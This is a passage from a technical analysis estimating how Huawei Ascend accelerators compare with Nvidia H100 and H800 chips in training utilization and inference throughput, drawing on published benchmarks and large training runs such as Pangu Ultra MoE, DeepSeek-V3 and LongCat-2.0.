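| 20-core 910B, 313 TFLOPS | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 910C, 376 TFLOPS | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The chip was probably a 910B3. If so, the top two rows are estimates from the test itself, and the 910C row is an extrapolation that assumes the same MFU, although each 910C die has more cores sharing the same memory bandwidth.

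On any of these readings, the difference in peak performance explains most of the gap. A 910B3 has 0.30 of an H100's peak performance, and its lower MFU reduces the ratio only to 0.27 with the AI-written programs. A 910C has 0.76 of the H100's peak, and its lower MFU reduces the ratio to 0.69 with those programs, or 0.63 with the standard frameworks.

Even so, the 910B3 fell further short of its specifications than the table suggests. He and colleagues profiled a similar model on the H100 and found that simple steps such as normalization and parameter updates took 24 percent of the computing time. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of these steps, which add almost nothing to the operation count. The 910B3 has nearly half the H100's bandwidth but only 0.30 times its arithmetic speed, so these steps should take up a smaller share of its time. A rough calculation from that profile gives the 910B3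 an MFU about a tenth higher than the H100's. Its measured MFU was 9 percent lower than the H100's, so the shortfall from the calculated figure is closer to a fifth.

Weak vector units, which handle many of these simple steps, may be part of the reason. *AscendFHE* lists the 910B3 at 4.6 trillion integer additions per second, which is 0.18 times the 25.6 trillion it lists for the H100 PCIe, a slower version of the H100. For matrix multiplication, the ratio between the same two chips is 0.39. Training relies on vector operations other than integer addition, so this is only weak evidence.

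Two differences between the tests also probably made Ascend look worse. The H100 processed four sequences at a time and the Ascend device only two, so the Ascend device's fixed delays were spread over less work. Only the Ascend program used Muon, an optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into parameter updates) that needs extra matrix multiplications. The MFU calculation leaves out this extra work. Based on the model's dimensions, it should be only 1 or 2 percent of the arithmetic, but it can take a larger share of the time. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperParallel-FSDP*, cut the time per training step by 5 to 16 percent on 16 Ascend devices by changing how the devices divided Muon's work.

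The H100 result may also have had room to improve. The agent's work on this model ended before its twelfth accepted round, but with another model on the H100 it was still making gains after more than 30.

### From two devices to thousands

Ascend's MFU was already lower in the long run on 32 devices than on two devices. It fell from 40.2 to 33.6 percent with MindSpeed and from 46.4 to 37.0 percent with the AI-written program. MindSpeed's drop is the better guide to the effect of scale, because the agent's programs for the long runs seem to have been less refined. Its program for a smaller model reached 30.6 percent in the speed test but only 24.9 percent in a long run, both on two devices.

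He and colleagues did not train the 1B model on 32 H100s. Their nearest comparison is a model half the size, whose MFU under Megatron-LM fell by 8 percent, from 43.9 percent on two H100s to 40.3 percent on 16, though the two versions of the model differed slightly. If the 1B model's MFU were 0 to 8 percent lower on 32 H100s than on two, the 910C's training ratio with the standard frameworks would be 0.53 to 0.57 on 32 devices, down from 0.63 on two.

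The documentation for MindSpeed LLM, Huawei's library for training language models, lists an MFU of 69.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, 44.1 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model on 32, and 31.7 percent for Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, on 64. The model and the number of chips change together, so the effect of scale cannot be separated from the effect of the model. There are also no matching H100 runs. He and colleagues measured only 40 percent for MindSpeed, far below Huawei's highest figure. Sources may count operations differently, so their MFU figures may not be comparable without checking the method each used.

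A two-device test barely involves the network. Each device held a full copy of the model and processed 40 sequences before exchanging gradients. On a 910B3, this means roughly nine seconds of computing for each exchange of a few gigabytes. Developers of the largest models have to split the model across chips, which then exchange data within every layer.

Sun and colleagues argue that on thousands of dies, the way communication is organized determines how efficient training is. However, their largest test used 384 chips, no more than a single supernode can hold. Even on 16 dies, their changes to the way chips store and exchange parameters cut the time per step by 30 percent compared with a standard PyTorch setup. They measured this only on Ascend, so the result shows how much software can matter but not how Nvidia chips would compare.

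The matched test also used a dense model, while many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. On eight H100s, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model running AI-written software reached an MFU of 27.6 percent, about half that of the dense 1B model. He and colleagues ran no such model on Ascend. Ascend's fast links could help, as they did in the dispatch and combine operations, but the smaller matrices and uneven load on the experts could reduce performance. A short job on two devices also can't show how often a fault would stop a cluster of thousands, or how long the cluster would take to restart.

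## Measurements of inference throughput

In the most detailed published tests, which ran DeepSeek-R1 on well-tuned software, a 910C achieved about 90 percent of an H100's throughput in both prefill and decode. The widely quoted figure is 60 percent, but no test data for it survives. The 90 percent figure is less reliable than it seems, because Huawei's engineers ran the Ascend tests themselves and took the Nvidia results from other people's publications.

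### The 60 percent figure

In February 2025 AGI Hunt, a WeChat account, reported that DeepSeek had tested the 910C. Qi, writing in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, gave the result as "up to 60 percent" of the H100's performance "in reasoning tasks". "Reasoning" is probably a mistranslation of 推理, which can also mean "inference". Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* omitted "up to" and credited the figure to DeepSeek's researchers. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware still attributed the figure to "earlier DeepSeek testing".

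None of these articles gives the model, number format, batch size or prompt length, or says whether the test covered prefill, decode or both. xpu.pub traces the figure to "since-deleted" DeepSeek reports and notes that details are unavailable. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek has historically converted its models to INT8 to run them on 910Cs. The test may therefore have compared INT8 on the 910C with FP8 on the Nvidia chip, but this is a guess.

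The 60 percent figure may be weak evidence about inference performance. xpu.pub points out that it is in line with the ratio of the two chips' peak BF16 performance. Huawei's figure of 752 TFLOPS gives a ratio of 0.76, but two 20-core dies like the 910B3's would have a combined peak of 626 TFLOPS, or 0.63 of an H100's. So DeepSeek may have tested a weaker version of the 910C that used its arithmetic units about as efficiently as the H100 did, or a full-strength 910C that used them about a fifth less efficiently. It is also possible that someone calculated the 60 percent from the chips' specifications instead of measuring it.

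The same reports cite "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin" as saying that Chinese chips are unreliable in long training runs. The research firm TrendForce traces this remark to AGI Hunt as well, and neither it nor Tom's Hardware gives Jin's position at DeepSeek. The affiliation is probably a mistake. A Yuchen Jin who often commented on DeepSeek online in early 2025 was co-founder and chief technology officer of Hyperbolic, an American company that rents out GPUs. If this is the same person, the remark is an outside engineer's opinion rather than a report from DeepSeek's own training runs.

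### DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384

The CloudMatrix384 study is far better documented. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese inference company SiliconFlow, used 256 of the 384 chips in one supernode. They assigned 96 chips to prefill, in six groups of 16, and the other 160 to decode, in one group. Because the two stages ran on separate chips, each has its own throughput figure.

The model was DeepSeek-R1 in INT8. In the main test, prompts were 4,096 tokens long, and each prefill chip processed 16,384 tokens at a time. During decode, the system used multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts one token ahead and checks the prediction in the next step. Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 percent of these predictions were correct, so an average step produced 1.7 tokens. The H100 result they used for comparison rests on the same assumption.

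Converting the model to INT8 did it little harm. Zuo and colleagues compared their INT8 version with the one on DeepSeek's online service across 16 benchmarks. The INT8 version scored higher on five, and its largest loss was 0.73 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese.

The figures for Nvidia's H100 come from the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, and those for Nvidia's H800 come from DeepSeek. All figures are in tokens per second per chip.

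| Stage | Nvidia system | Nvidia chip | 910C | Inference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 5,655 | 0.90 |
| Prefill, ideal load balancing | H100, SGLang | 7,417 | 6,688 | 0.90 |
| Prefill | H800, DeepSeek blog | 4,026 | 5,655 | 1.40 |
| Prefill, near-ideal load balancing | H800, DeepSeek profile | 7,839 | 6,688 | 0.85 |
| Decode | H100, SGLang | 2,172 | 1,943 | 0.89 |
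| Decode | H800, DeepSeek blog | 1,850 | 1,943 | 1.05 |
| Decode | H800, DeepSeek profile | 2,325 | 1,943 | 0.84 |

The 910C's throughput relative to the H100's is almost the same in prefill and decode, so the mix of the two hardly affects the overall ratio. A request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 256-token answer takes 0.86 seconds of chip time on 910Cs and 0.77 seconds on H100s, so the 910C's throughput per chip is 0.90 times the H100's.

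A prefill ratio of 0.90 is higher than the 0.76 that the specifications predict for work limited by arithmetic. The 910C's faster network is a likely reason. In both SGLang and Huawei's system, the chips can split a batch in two and compute on one half while they exchange tokens for the other. Splitting batches this way raised decode throughput by 6 to 9 percent on the 910C, whereas SGLang's developers reported 35 percent on H100s. Zuo and colleagues explain that the gain is smaller on the 910C because its faster network leaves less waiting time to hide. H100s wait longer, and splitting the batch probably doesn't hide all of that time.

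### Tokens per unit of peak performance

Huawei's engineers prefer to divide throughput by the chip's peak performance in TFLOPS, and they emphasize in the study's abstract that the 910C beats the published Nvidia results on this measure. The 910C processes 3.76 tokens per second per TFLOPS in prefill, against 3.18 for the H100 with SGLang, and 1.29 against 1.10 in decode.

The measure is essentially MFU in other units, so it shows how fully a chip uses its peak compute, not how much work it does. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token in a forward pass, leaving out part of the attention calculation. At the measured speeds, MFU is about 28 percent on the 910C and 24 percent on the H100 in prefill, and about 10 and 8 percent in decode. The 910C's MFU is therefore about 1.18 times the H100's, but its peak compute is only 0.76 times as high, and 1.18 × 0.76 gives the 0.90 in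 the table. In the matched training test on two devices, Ascend's MFU was instead 9 to 17 percent below the H100's.

Per unit of arithmetic capacity, the 910C's decode throughput is 17 percent higher than the H100's. Per unit of memory bandwidth, it is 6 percent lower, at 607 tokens per second for each TB/s compared with 648. Memory bandwidth often limits decode, so dividing by bandwidth is at least as reasonable as dividing by arithmetic capacity.

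Huawei's measure matters for a cap that counts H100-equivalents, which also measure peak performance. A fleet of 910Cs rated at 1,000 H100-equivalents would do the inference work of about 1,180 H100s running SGLang. For a cap that counts chips, the relevant figure is still 0.90.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Zuo and colleagues did not test any Nvidia chips themselves. They tried to match the conditions of published tests, but the Nvidia baseline is still very uncertain. DeepSeek's two prefill figures for the H800 differ by a factor of almost two, which is more than any gap in the table between the H800 and the 910C. No batch size is given for the lower figure. Zuo and colleagues suspect that the higher figure reflects a nearly ideal spread of work among the model's experts.

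Load balancing also affects the Ascend figures. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips holding the busier experts delay the rest. The prefill figure in the study's abstract, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share. The measured figure is 5,655. Dividing the projection by SGLang's ordinary result of 6,288 would give a ratio of 1.06 and put the 910C ahead, so combining the abstract's Ascend figure with an Nvidia figure from elsewhere can easily lead to the wrong answer.

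In the decode tests, each H100 served 128 users and gave each of them a token every 55.6 milliseconds, while each 910C served 96 users at 49.4 milliseconds. This difference favors the H100, because a slower pace allows more users and higher total throughput. In another of the study's tests, a 910C served 24 users at 24.6 milliseconds. If the time per token keeps rising with the number of users at the rate between these two 910C results, and the chip's memory has room for the extra users, a 910C could serve about 114 users at the H100's pace and produce about 2,050 tokens per second. The ratio would then be 0.94.

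Another discrepancy points the other way. A chip that gives 128 users a token every 55.6 milliseconds should produce 2,302 tokens per second, but the study reports 2,172 for the H100. The 910C's figures are consistent, since 96 users at 49.4 milliseconds per token works out to 1,943 tokens per second. If 2,302 is correct, the decode ratio is 0.84 without the adjustment for latency and 0.89 with it. A fair reading of the study therefore puts the decode ratio between 0.84 and 0.94.

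The difference in who produced the figures is harder to correct for. Huawei's engineers wrote the 910C's low-level code, chose the configuration and had a commercial interest in the outcome, while the H100 figures come from an open-source project. The ratio therefore compares a manufacturer's best effort with a good public program, and Nvidia's own engineers might have got more out of the H100. Still, the study shows that a large group of 910Cs can run a leading model of early 2025 at close to the speed that H100 owners were publicly reporting.

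### How latency targets change the result

A company that serves a model has to trade speed for each user against total throughput, because larger batches make each step slower. Zuo and colleagues measured the trade-off on the 910C:

| Users per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Time per token in ms, achieved (target) | Prompt and answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 538 | 14.9 (15) | 4,096 + 256 |
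| 24 | 974 | 24.6 (30) | 4,096 + 256 |
| 96 | 1,943 | 49.4 (50) | 4,096 + 256 |
| 112 | 2,360 | 47.4 (50) | 2,048 + 256 |
| 128 | 2,733 | 46.8 (50) | 1,024 + 1,024 |

Tightening the latency target from 50 to 15 milliseconds, with the same prompts and answers, cuts throughput by a factor of 3.6. Across the whole table, throughput varies by a factor of five for the same chip and model. Dividing each row's throughput by the H100's 2,172 tokens per second would give "inference ratios" from 0.25 to 1.26. Most of these ratios are meaningless because the H100's throughput would also change under different test conditions, but a careless comparison could produce any of them.

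The true ratio would stay at 0.9 only if the H100's throughput also fell by a factor of 3.6, and there is reason to think it would fall further. With only eight users per chip, the average expert receives about 40 tokens per step instead of 480, so memory bandwidth becomes the limit and the roofline ratio for the expert layers rises from 0.76 to 0.96.

The network probably has the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 671 GB of memory at 8 bits, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s, so H100s have to exchange tokens over the slower links between servers. Delays in this exchange matter more when each step has to be short. Requiring faster responses might therefore reduce throughput more on H100s than on 910Cs. The study has no H100 measurements at 15 or 30 milliseconds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

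Throughput also depends on other settings. Multi-token prediction raised the 910C's decode throughput by 6 to 49 percent, with the largest gains in small batches. Prefill is faster when the system has already processed part of a prompt, because it can load the stored results instead of recalculating them. When 90 percent of each prompt was in the cache, prefill was 2.28 times as fast as with no cache. Skipping 90 percent of the calculation would have made it ten times as fast if loading took no time, so loading and other overheads evidently took up much of the time saved. Using the supernode's fast network for the cache, instead of the ordinary data center network, raised throughput by up to 52 percent. For a service with heavily repeated prompts, the throughput ratio between two chips may depend as much on the storage and network around them as on the chips themselves.

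### Other tests on the 910B and 910C

Huawei's own software soon improved on these results. In August 2025, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens per second per 910C in decode, at 50 milliseconds per token. The test used 144 chips, each serving 120 users. All prompts went through prefill before decode began, so the figure is peak decode speed rather than the steady output of a working service. A second arrangement, which put attention and the experts on different chips and used the whole supernode, also reached 2,400 tokens per second per chip.

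That is 24 percent more than Zuo and colleagues measured, and 1.10 times the H100's 2,172. Part of the gain comes from more of the guessed tokens being accepted. Each step took about 93 milliseconds and each user received a token every 50 milliseconds on average, so a step produced about 1.86 tokens per user, compared with the 1.7 assumed in the earlier tests. At 1.7, the time per token would be 54.7 milliseconds and the throughput about 2,190, which is 1.01 times the H100's at almost the same speed per user. If the conversations were equally long, a 910C with Huawei's later software matched an H100 with SGLang's earlier software. Establishing parity would also require an up-to-date figure for SGLang.

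Users with other software have got much lower throughput from the same hardware. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025) compares three serving programs on the 910B and 910C, with prompts and answers of fixed length. One of them, vLLM-Ascend, is the Ascend version of the open-source program vLLM. It could not meet the required time per token when running DeepSeek-R1 on the 910C, and the report leaves it out of that comparison. The report includes no tests of Nvidia chips, so it gives no equivalence ratio, but it shows that the choice of software could determine whether a 910C met a latency target.

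*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes an outsider's experience with a later version of vLLM-Ascend. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two jobs on 16 Ascend 910 devices with 64 GB of memory each, which could be 910Bs or single dies of 910Cs. One job was to grade tens of thousands of answers from each of 20 other language models, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash converted to INT8.

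Throughput peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six streams, dozens of requests were waiting, total throughput fell, and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Each stream must have carried several requests, so four streams does not mean four users. Under sustained load, faults in the chip's low-level code also occasionally crashed the service. Yu set up a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it if it had stopped. A restart took several minutes.

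The second job, a version of the model that could also read images, was harder to run. Yu wrote twelve patches to get the two jobs running, and for the image model had to switch off a fused operation that combines calculation with the exchange of tokens between experts. Such operations helped make Huawei's own system fast. The image model's benchmark scores matched or exceeded those of a reference version, so the chips eventually produced correct results.

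Yu blames the low ceiling on immature software and expects the same work to go better on Nvidia chips. The study did not test this on Nvidia chips, and Yu describes the throughput measurements as coarse, so it is better evidence of the engineering work Ascend requires than of any particular ratio. Together with the xLLM result, it suggests that a developer can get a ratio of 0.9 with Huawei's engineers on the project, but that a university or small company may get far less.

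### DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950DT

The gap in software support had narrowed by 2026, at least for DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), a study for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software could run DeepSeek V4 properly on the day it came out. Only Nvidia's could do so when DeepSeek released V3 and R1. Part of DeepSeek's official service for V4 ran on Huawei chips from the first day.

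Shan and colleagues examined a recording of when each part of the Ascend 950DT was busy during three decode steps, with the smaller Flash version of V4 divided among 16 devices. Huawei's software ran calculation and communication at the same time, and it ran the expert that every token uses entirely within the time the chip spent on the other experts. A dedicated communication engine on the 950 series moves data between chips without taking up the arithmetic cores. The recording indicates that the code is well optimized, but it does not give throughput per chip. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues said they planned to test Huawei's chips against Nvidia's H200 and B200 with the same benchmark program, which would remove the main weakness of the CloudMatrix384 comparison.

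Even a matched test would need to be dated, because software improvements can quickly change the results. Shan and colleagues followed Nvidia and AMD chips for about six weeks after V4 came out. Software changes alone raised the B200's throughput per megawatt from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second, at 50 tokens per second per user. AMD's MI355X, which had barely worked at first, improved more than a hundredfold in 26 days. An equivalence ratio measured in the first weeks after a release can therefore reflect how quickly programmers optimized the software for each chip more than differences between the chips themselves.

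Huawei's V4 results also differ in their unit: they give the time per decode step, whereas most Nvidia results give the time per token. With multi-token prediction, one step can yield several tokens, depending on how predictable the text is. If a step takes 40 milliseconds, a user receives a token every 20 milliseconds when steps yield two tokens on average, but about every 27 milliseconds when they yield 1.5. Shan and colleagues consider Huawei's method elegant because users can apply the average for their own text. Anyone comparing the two companies' results first has to divide Huawei's time per step by the average number of tokens per step.

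The first detailed figures from a live service appeared on December 1, 2026, when DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), prompts averaged 98,440 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 137.9 tokens per second. The article's headline wrongly gives this per-user speed as the output of a whole card, which can serve many users at once.

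In prefill, each 950DT processed 26,030 new tokens per second. Counting tokens whose results were already in the cache, which made up 97.2 percent of the input, raises this to 929,600. Both figures are valid for the same chip in the same service, but they differ by a factor of 36. 凤凰网 gives no decode throughput per card.

DeepSeek did not publish a matching Nvidia figure, but Faisal (2026) gives a hint in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reporting that DeepSeek listed an unnamed system with a median wait of 205 milliseconds. The 950DT took 35 percent longer. This difference in delay cannot be converted into a throughput ratio.

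Revenue comes closer to what an equivalence ratio measures. At off-peak prices, each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan per hour, or about $17. 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* gives DeepSeek's earlier figure for the same model as $38 per card per hour, also at off-peak rates. If the earlier cluster consisted of Nvidia chips, a 950DT did about 0.45 times as much work as one of them. A 950DT has 0.22 times the rated FP8 performance of a B200 and half its rated memory bandwidth, so 0.45 would be plausible for a B200. But DeepSeek did not name the hardware behind the $38, and its serving program runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The Ascend figure also covers only two hours of traffic, so demand and the share of cached tokens may have differed.

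## Reports from large training runs

Developers have trained several very large models on Ascend chips, but each chip did far less work than an Nvidia chip does in a comparable run. In the closest match, a chip that was probably a 910B did about 0.16 times the useful work of an H800. A 910C that used its arithmetic units equally well would do 0.31 to 0.44 times as much as an H800. Most of the gap comes from the Ascend chip's lower peak performance, and much of the rest from the H800's use of FP8.

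### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's Pangu team described two runs in the spring of 2025. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) covers a dense model with 135 billion parameters, which the team trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. MFU was about 43 percent after the team chose how to divide the model among the chips. It rose to over 52 percent once they merged many small operations and sped up the handling of long texts.

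Much of the work on dividing the model went into cutting idle time. The team placed successive groups of layers on different chips, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. A batch goes forward through the stages and then backward to the first one. Chips at the end of the pipeline therefore wait at the start for work to reach them, and again at the finish while the chips at the front complete the backward pass. The front chips wait in between, until work comes back to them. If the pipeline has *p* stages and the batch is split into *n* smaller ones, the idle share is

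$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+n}$$

Pangu Ultra's pipeline had 8 stages and 16 small batches, which gives an idle share of 7/23, or 30 percent. The team cut this to 6.8 percent by giving each chip six separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block, which has the same effect as raising *n* to 96. The formula also shows one reason larger clusters are less efficient, whoever makes the chips. Doubling the number of chips without enlarging the batch would halve *n* and raise the idle share to about 13 percent.

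Huawei did not name the chip, but its 64 GB of memory and the eight-chip servers with 200-gigabit links between them fit a 910B better than a supernode of 910Cs. Converting the MFU into throughput precisely requires knowing the exact model. If the chip was a 910B3 with a peak of 313 TFLOPS, an MFU of 52 percent means about 163 TFLOPS of useful work, or 200 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, the run would have taken at least 93 days.

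The second model was a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, of which it uses 39 billion for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30.0 percent and 1.46 million tokens per second on about 6,000 chips, compared with 18.9 percent and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips with earlier software. Huawei described the training data but did not give the number of tokens.

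The MFU is lower than for the dense model partly because tokens have to move between experts and the load on the experts is uneven. Four groups of software changes raised MFU from 18.9 to 30.0 percent. The largest gains, about 16 percent each, came from using memory better and from removing delays in the CPUs that send instructions to the Ascend chips. Overlapping communication with computation gave a gain of 11 percent, and merging small operations gave 6 percent.

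The team also shaped the model to suit the chip. They simulated about 10,000 possible designs on the 910B, and that choice of chip is the best clue to the hardware used in the training run. One of the eight finalists matched DeepSeek-V3 in width and in the number of layers and experts. The team chose a slightly wider version because it ran faster in the simulation.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C

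The most detailed account of large-scale training on the 910C is *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The institute took DeepSeek's finished V4 models and trained them further on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. It first continued the original style of training on specialist texts, then fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 worked examples. Although this was post-training, both stages updated all the parameters, so they belong with training rather than inference.

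On the larger model, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the open-source recipe achieved an MFU of 11.67 percent, and the institute raised this to 34.22 percent on the same hardware. A developer using the open-source recipe would therefore have got about a third of the institute's throughput. This difference is far larger than the gap between Ascend and Nvidia in the matched test on two devices.

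Communication took 52 percent of the devices' time in the training step that the institute profiled. Splitting individual layers among devices and synchronizing copies of the model accounted for 25 percent of device time, and passing data between pipeline stages for 19 percent. Exchanging tokens between experts took only 8 percent, which the institute credits to the supernode's fast network. Ascend's advantage in the dispatch and combine tests therefore carries over to training, but it affects a fairly small part of the work.

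Memory limited what the engineers could do about the rest. They reported 64 GB per "910C NPU", which means they were counting each die as an NPU. At first they had to split each layer among four dies to fit it in memory, which increased communication. They also rejected the schedule that DeepSeek uses to hide communication between experts, because it would have needed roughly twice as much memory for parameters and gradients, and each die was already using 52 to 55 GB.

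Another bottleneck was V4's sparse attention, which processes only selected parts of a long text. Its backward pass took 17 percent of the computing time, during which the arithmetic units were mostly idle, waiting for scattered data. An AI agent that rewrites Ascend code, similar in purpose to the one He and colleagues built, made this operation about 1.2 times as fast. New model designs can thus lower the training ratio until someone writes good Ascend code for them.

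### LongCat-2.0

The largest published run produced LongCat-2.0, a model released in June 2026 by Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token on average. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, compared its size to that of DeepSeek's latest flagship. According to the model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, training used more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days".

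杨 (2026), covering the launch in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reported a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips and a steady throughput of over a trillion tokens a day. Meituan also said it had improved MFU "1.5 times", but gave neither the starting value nor the result. The number of chips is not entirely certain. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, states that Meituan's official material leaves it out, while *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), Tabbit's summary of the company's technical blog, gives more than 50,000.

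Meituan has not named the chip, but its training software used HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips, which points to Ascend. Tech Buzz China infers that the chip was in the 910B class, because Meituan said it had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB, while a 910C has 128 GB. That inference fails if Meituan's engineers counted each die as a separate chip, as the Shenzhen institute did, because each die of a 910C has 64 GB.

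The cluster's layout suggests that Meituan used the 910C. Its superpods contained up to 48 machines, and a CloudMatrix384 supernode has 48 servers with eight 910Cs each. Tabbit notes that online commentators also favor the 910C because Meituan used HCCL, but this is weaker evidence because HCCL runs on both chips. If the 50,000 "chips" were dies, the cluster had about 25,000 packages, and every estimate per package doubles.

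A trillion tokens a day across 50,000 chips is about 231 tokens per second per chip. At six operations per active parameter for each token, this comes to 67 TFLOPS of useful work per chip, 20 percent more than Pangu Ultra MoE achieved a year earlier. The estimate assumes that the whole cluster was working on this run, and the token and chip counts are round numbers that Meituan gave as minimums.

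### Pangu Ultra MoE against DeepSeek-V3

None of these developers ran the same model on Nvidia chips, so a training ratio for large runs has to combine separate reports. The best pair to compare is Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3, because the models are similar. Both have 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, and each token goes to eight of those experts plus one that all tokens share.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or 1,543 tokens per second per chip. Huawei gives the number of chips for Pangu Ultra MoE only as "6K". The exact number was probably 6,144, since each copy of the model occupied 128 chips and 6,144 is 48 times 128. With 6,144 chips, the rate would be 238 tokens per second per chip.

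Multiplying by the active parameters corrects for the small difference in the work each token requires:

$$R_{\text{training}} = \frac{238 \times 39\text{ billion}}{1{,}543 \times 37\text{ billion}} \approx 0.16$$

If Huawei used exactly 6,000 chips, the ratio is 0.17. The table shows the same calculation for LongCat-2.0, with the results converted to TFLOPS using six operations per active parameter.

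| Run | Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Active parameters (billions) | Useful work per chip (TFLOPS) | Ratio to the H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 1,543 | 37 | 343 | 1 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | probably 910B | 238 | 39 | 56 | 0.16 |
| LongCat-2.0 | not named | 231 | 48 | 67 | 0.19 |

At these rates, Meituan's 50,000 chips did the work of about 9,700 H800s.

Three factors make up the ratio of 0.16. The 910B has a lower peak at BF16. DeepSeek also ran most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, which the 910B lacks. Whatever remains is a difference in how fully the chips used their arithmetic units. DeepSeek kept attention and some sensitive operations at higher precision, so suppose that 80 percent of the arithmetic ran in FP8. By the formula given earlier, the number format then contributes a factor of 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6. The other two factors depend on which 910B Huawei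 used:

| BF16 peak of the 910B (TFLOPS) | Peak performance | Number format | Utilization | Training ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 313 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 376 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The difference in peak performance is the largest part of the gap in every row. Utilization matters less than the number format, although the two are hard to separate. If all of DeepSeek's arithmetic had run in FP8, the format factor would be 0.5, and a 910B with a peak of 313 TFLOPS would have used its arithmetic units about as fully as the H800 did.

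If a 910C had the same utilization as the 910B in this run, its training ratio against the H800 would be 0.31 to 0.44. The range again reflects uncertainty about the 910B's peak. Without the factor for FP8, the ratio would be 0.51 to 0.73, which is close to the estimates from small jobs in which both chips trained in BF16 (0.63 to 0.69 on two devices, and 0.53 to 0.57 on 32 with standard software). So the large run shows no sign that Ascend's performance collapses at scale, at least while the cluster is running normally.

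The Shenzhen institute's result might suggest a higher ratio, depending on how the institute counted operations. An MFU of 34.22 percent on a 910C with a peak of 752 TFLOPS would be 257 TFLOPS of useful work, 0.75 times what the H800 achieved with DeepSeek-V3, a rather different model. As the next calculation shows, Huawei's own MFU for Pangu Ultra MoE is 1.5 to 2.2 times what the simple count gives. If the institute counted the same way, its ratio falls to between 0.35 and 0.5.

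The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 has several weaknesses. Huawei used three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which tends to lower throughput per chip. But Huawei measured a tuned training step, while DeepSeek's figure comes from the chip-hours for its whole pre-training stage and may include some interruptions. Each team also designed its model around its own hardware. The H800 has slower links than the H100, so the ratio to an H100 could be lower than 0.16. These effects push in different directions, and no data exist to measure them. Still, both figures come from expert teams working on their own systems, so the comparison is fairer in one respect than the CloudMatrix384 inference study, where Huawei's engineers compared their own system with an open-source program.

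### Why MFU hides the gap

Comparing only MFU overstates Ascend's performance relative to the H800. Huawei reports an MFU of 30.0 percent for Pangu Ultra MoE, while DeepSeek-V3's 343 TFLOPS is about 35 percent of the H800's BF16 peak. The ratio of the two percentages is 0.87, more than five times the actual ratio of throughputs.

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is hard to compare across chips, mainly because it is relative to each chip's own peak, and the H800's peak is roughly three times the 910B's. MFU also depends on which number format's peak is used. DeepSeek's 343 TFLOPS is 35 percent of the H800's BF16 peak but 17 percent of its FP8 peak, and both are legitimate ways to report the run.

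Methods of counting operations also differ. If training Pangu Ultra MoE achieved 56 TFLOPS of useful work per chip and this was 30.0 percent of the peak, the peak would be only 185 TFLOPS, but no 910B is rated below 280. The figures for the earlier version of the software, 18.9 percent and 0.61 million tokens per second, imply almost the same peak, so the discrepancy probably comes from a consistent counting method rather than an error.

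Attention could explain part of the discrepancy. The rule of six operations per parameter leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. For a model of this design, that work adds roughly 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the text and whether the count includes comparisons that the model skips. Even 50 percent would raise the implied peak only to about 280 TFLOPS, the rating of the slowest 910B. Huawei may also have counted calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, which MFU strictly excludes. The discrepancy hardly affects the training ratio of 0.16, which uses tokens per second rather than MFU.

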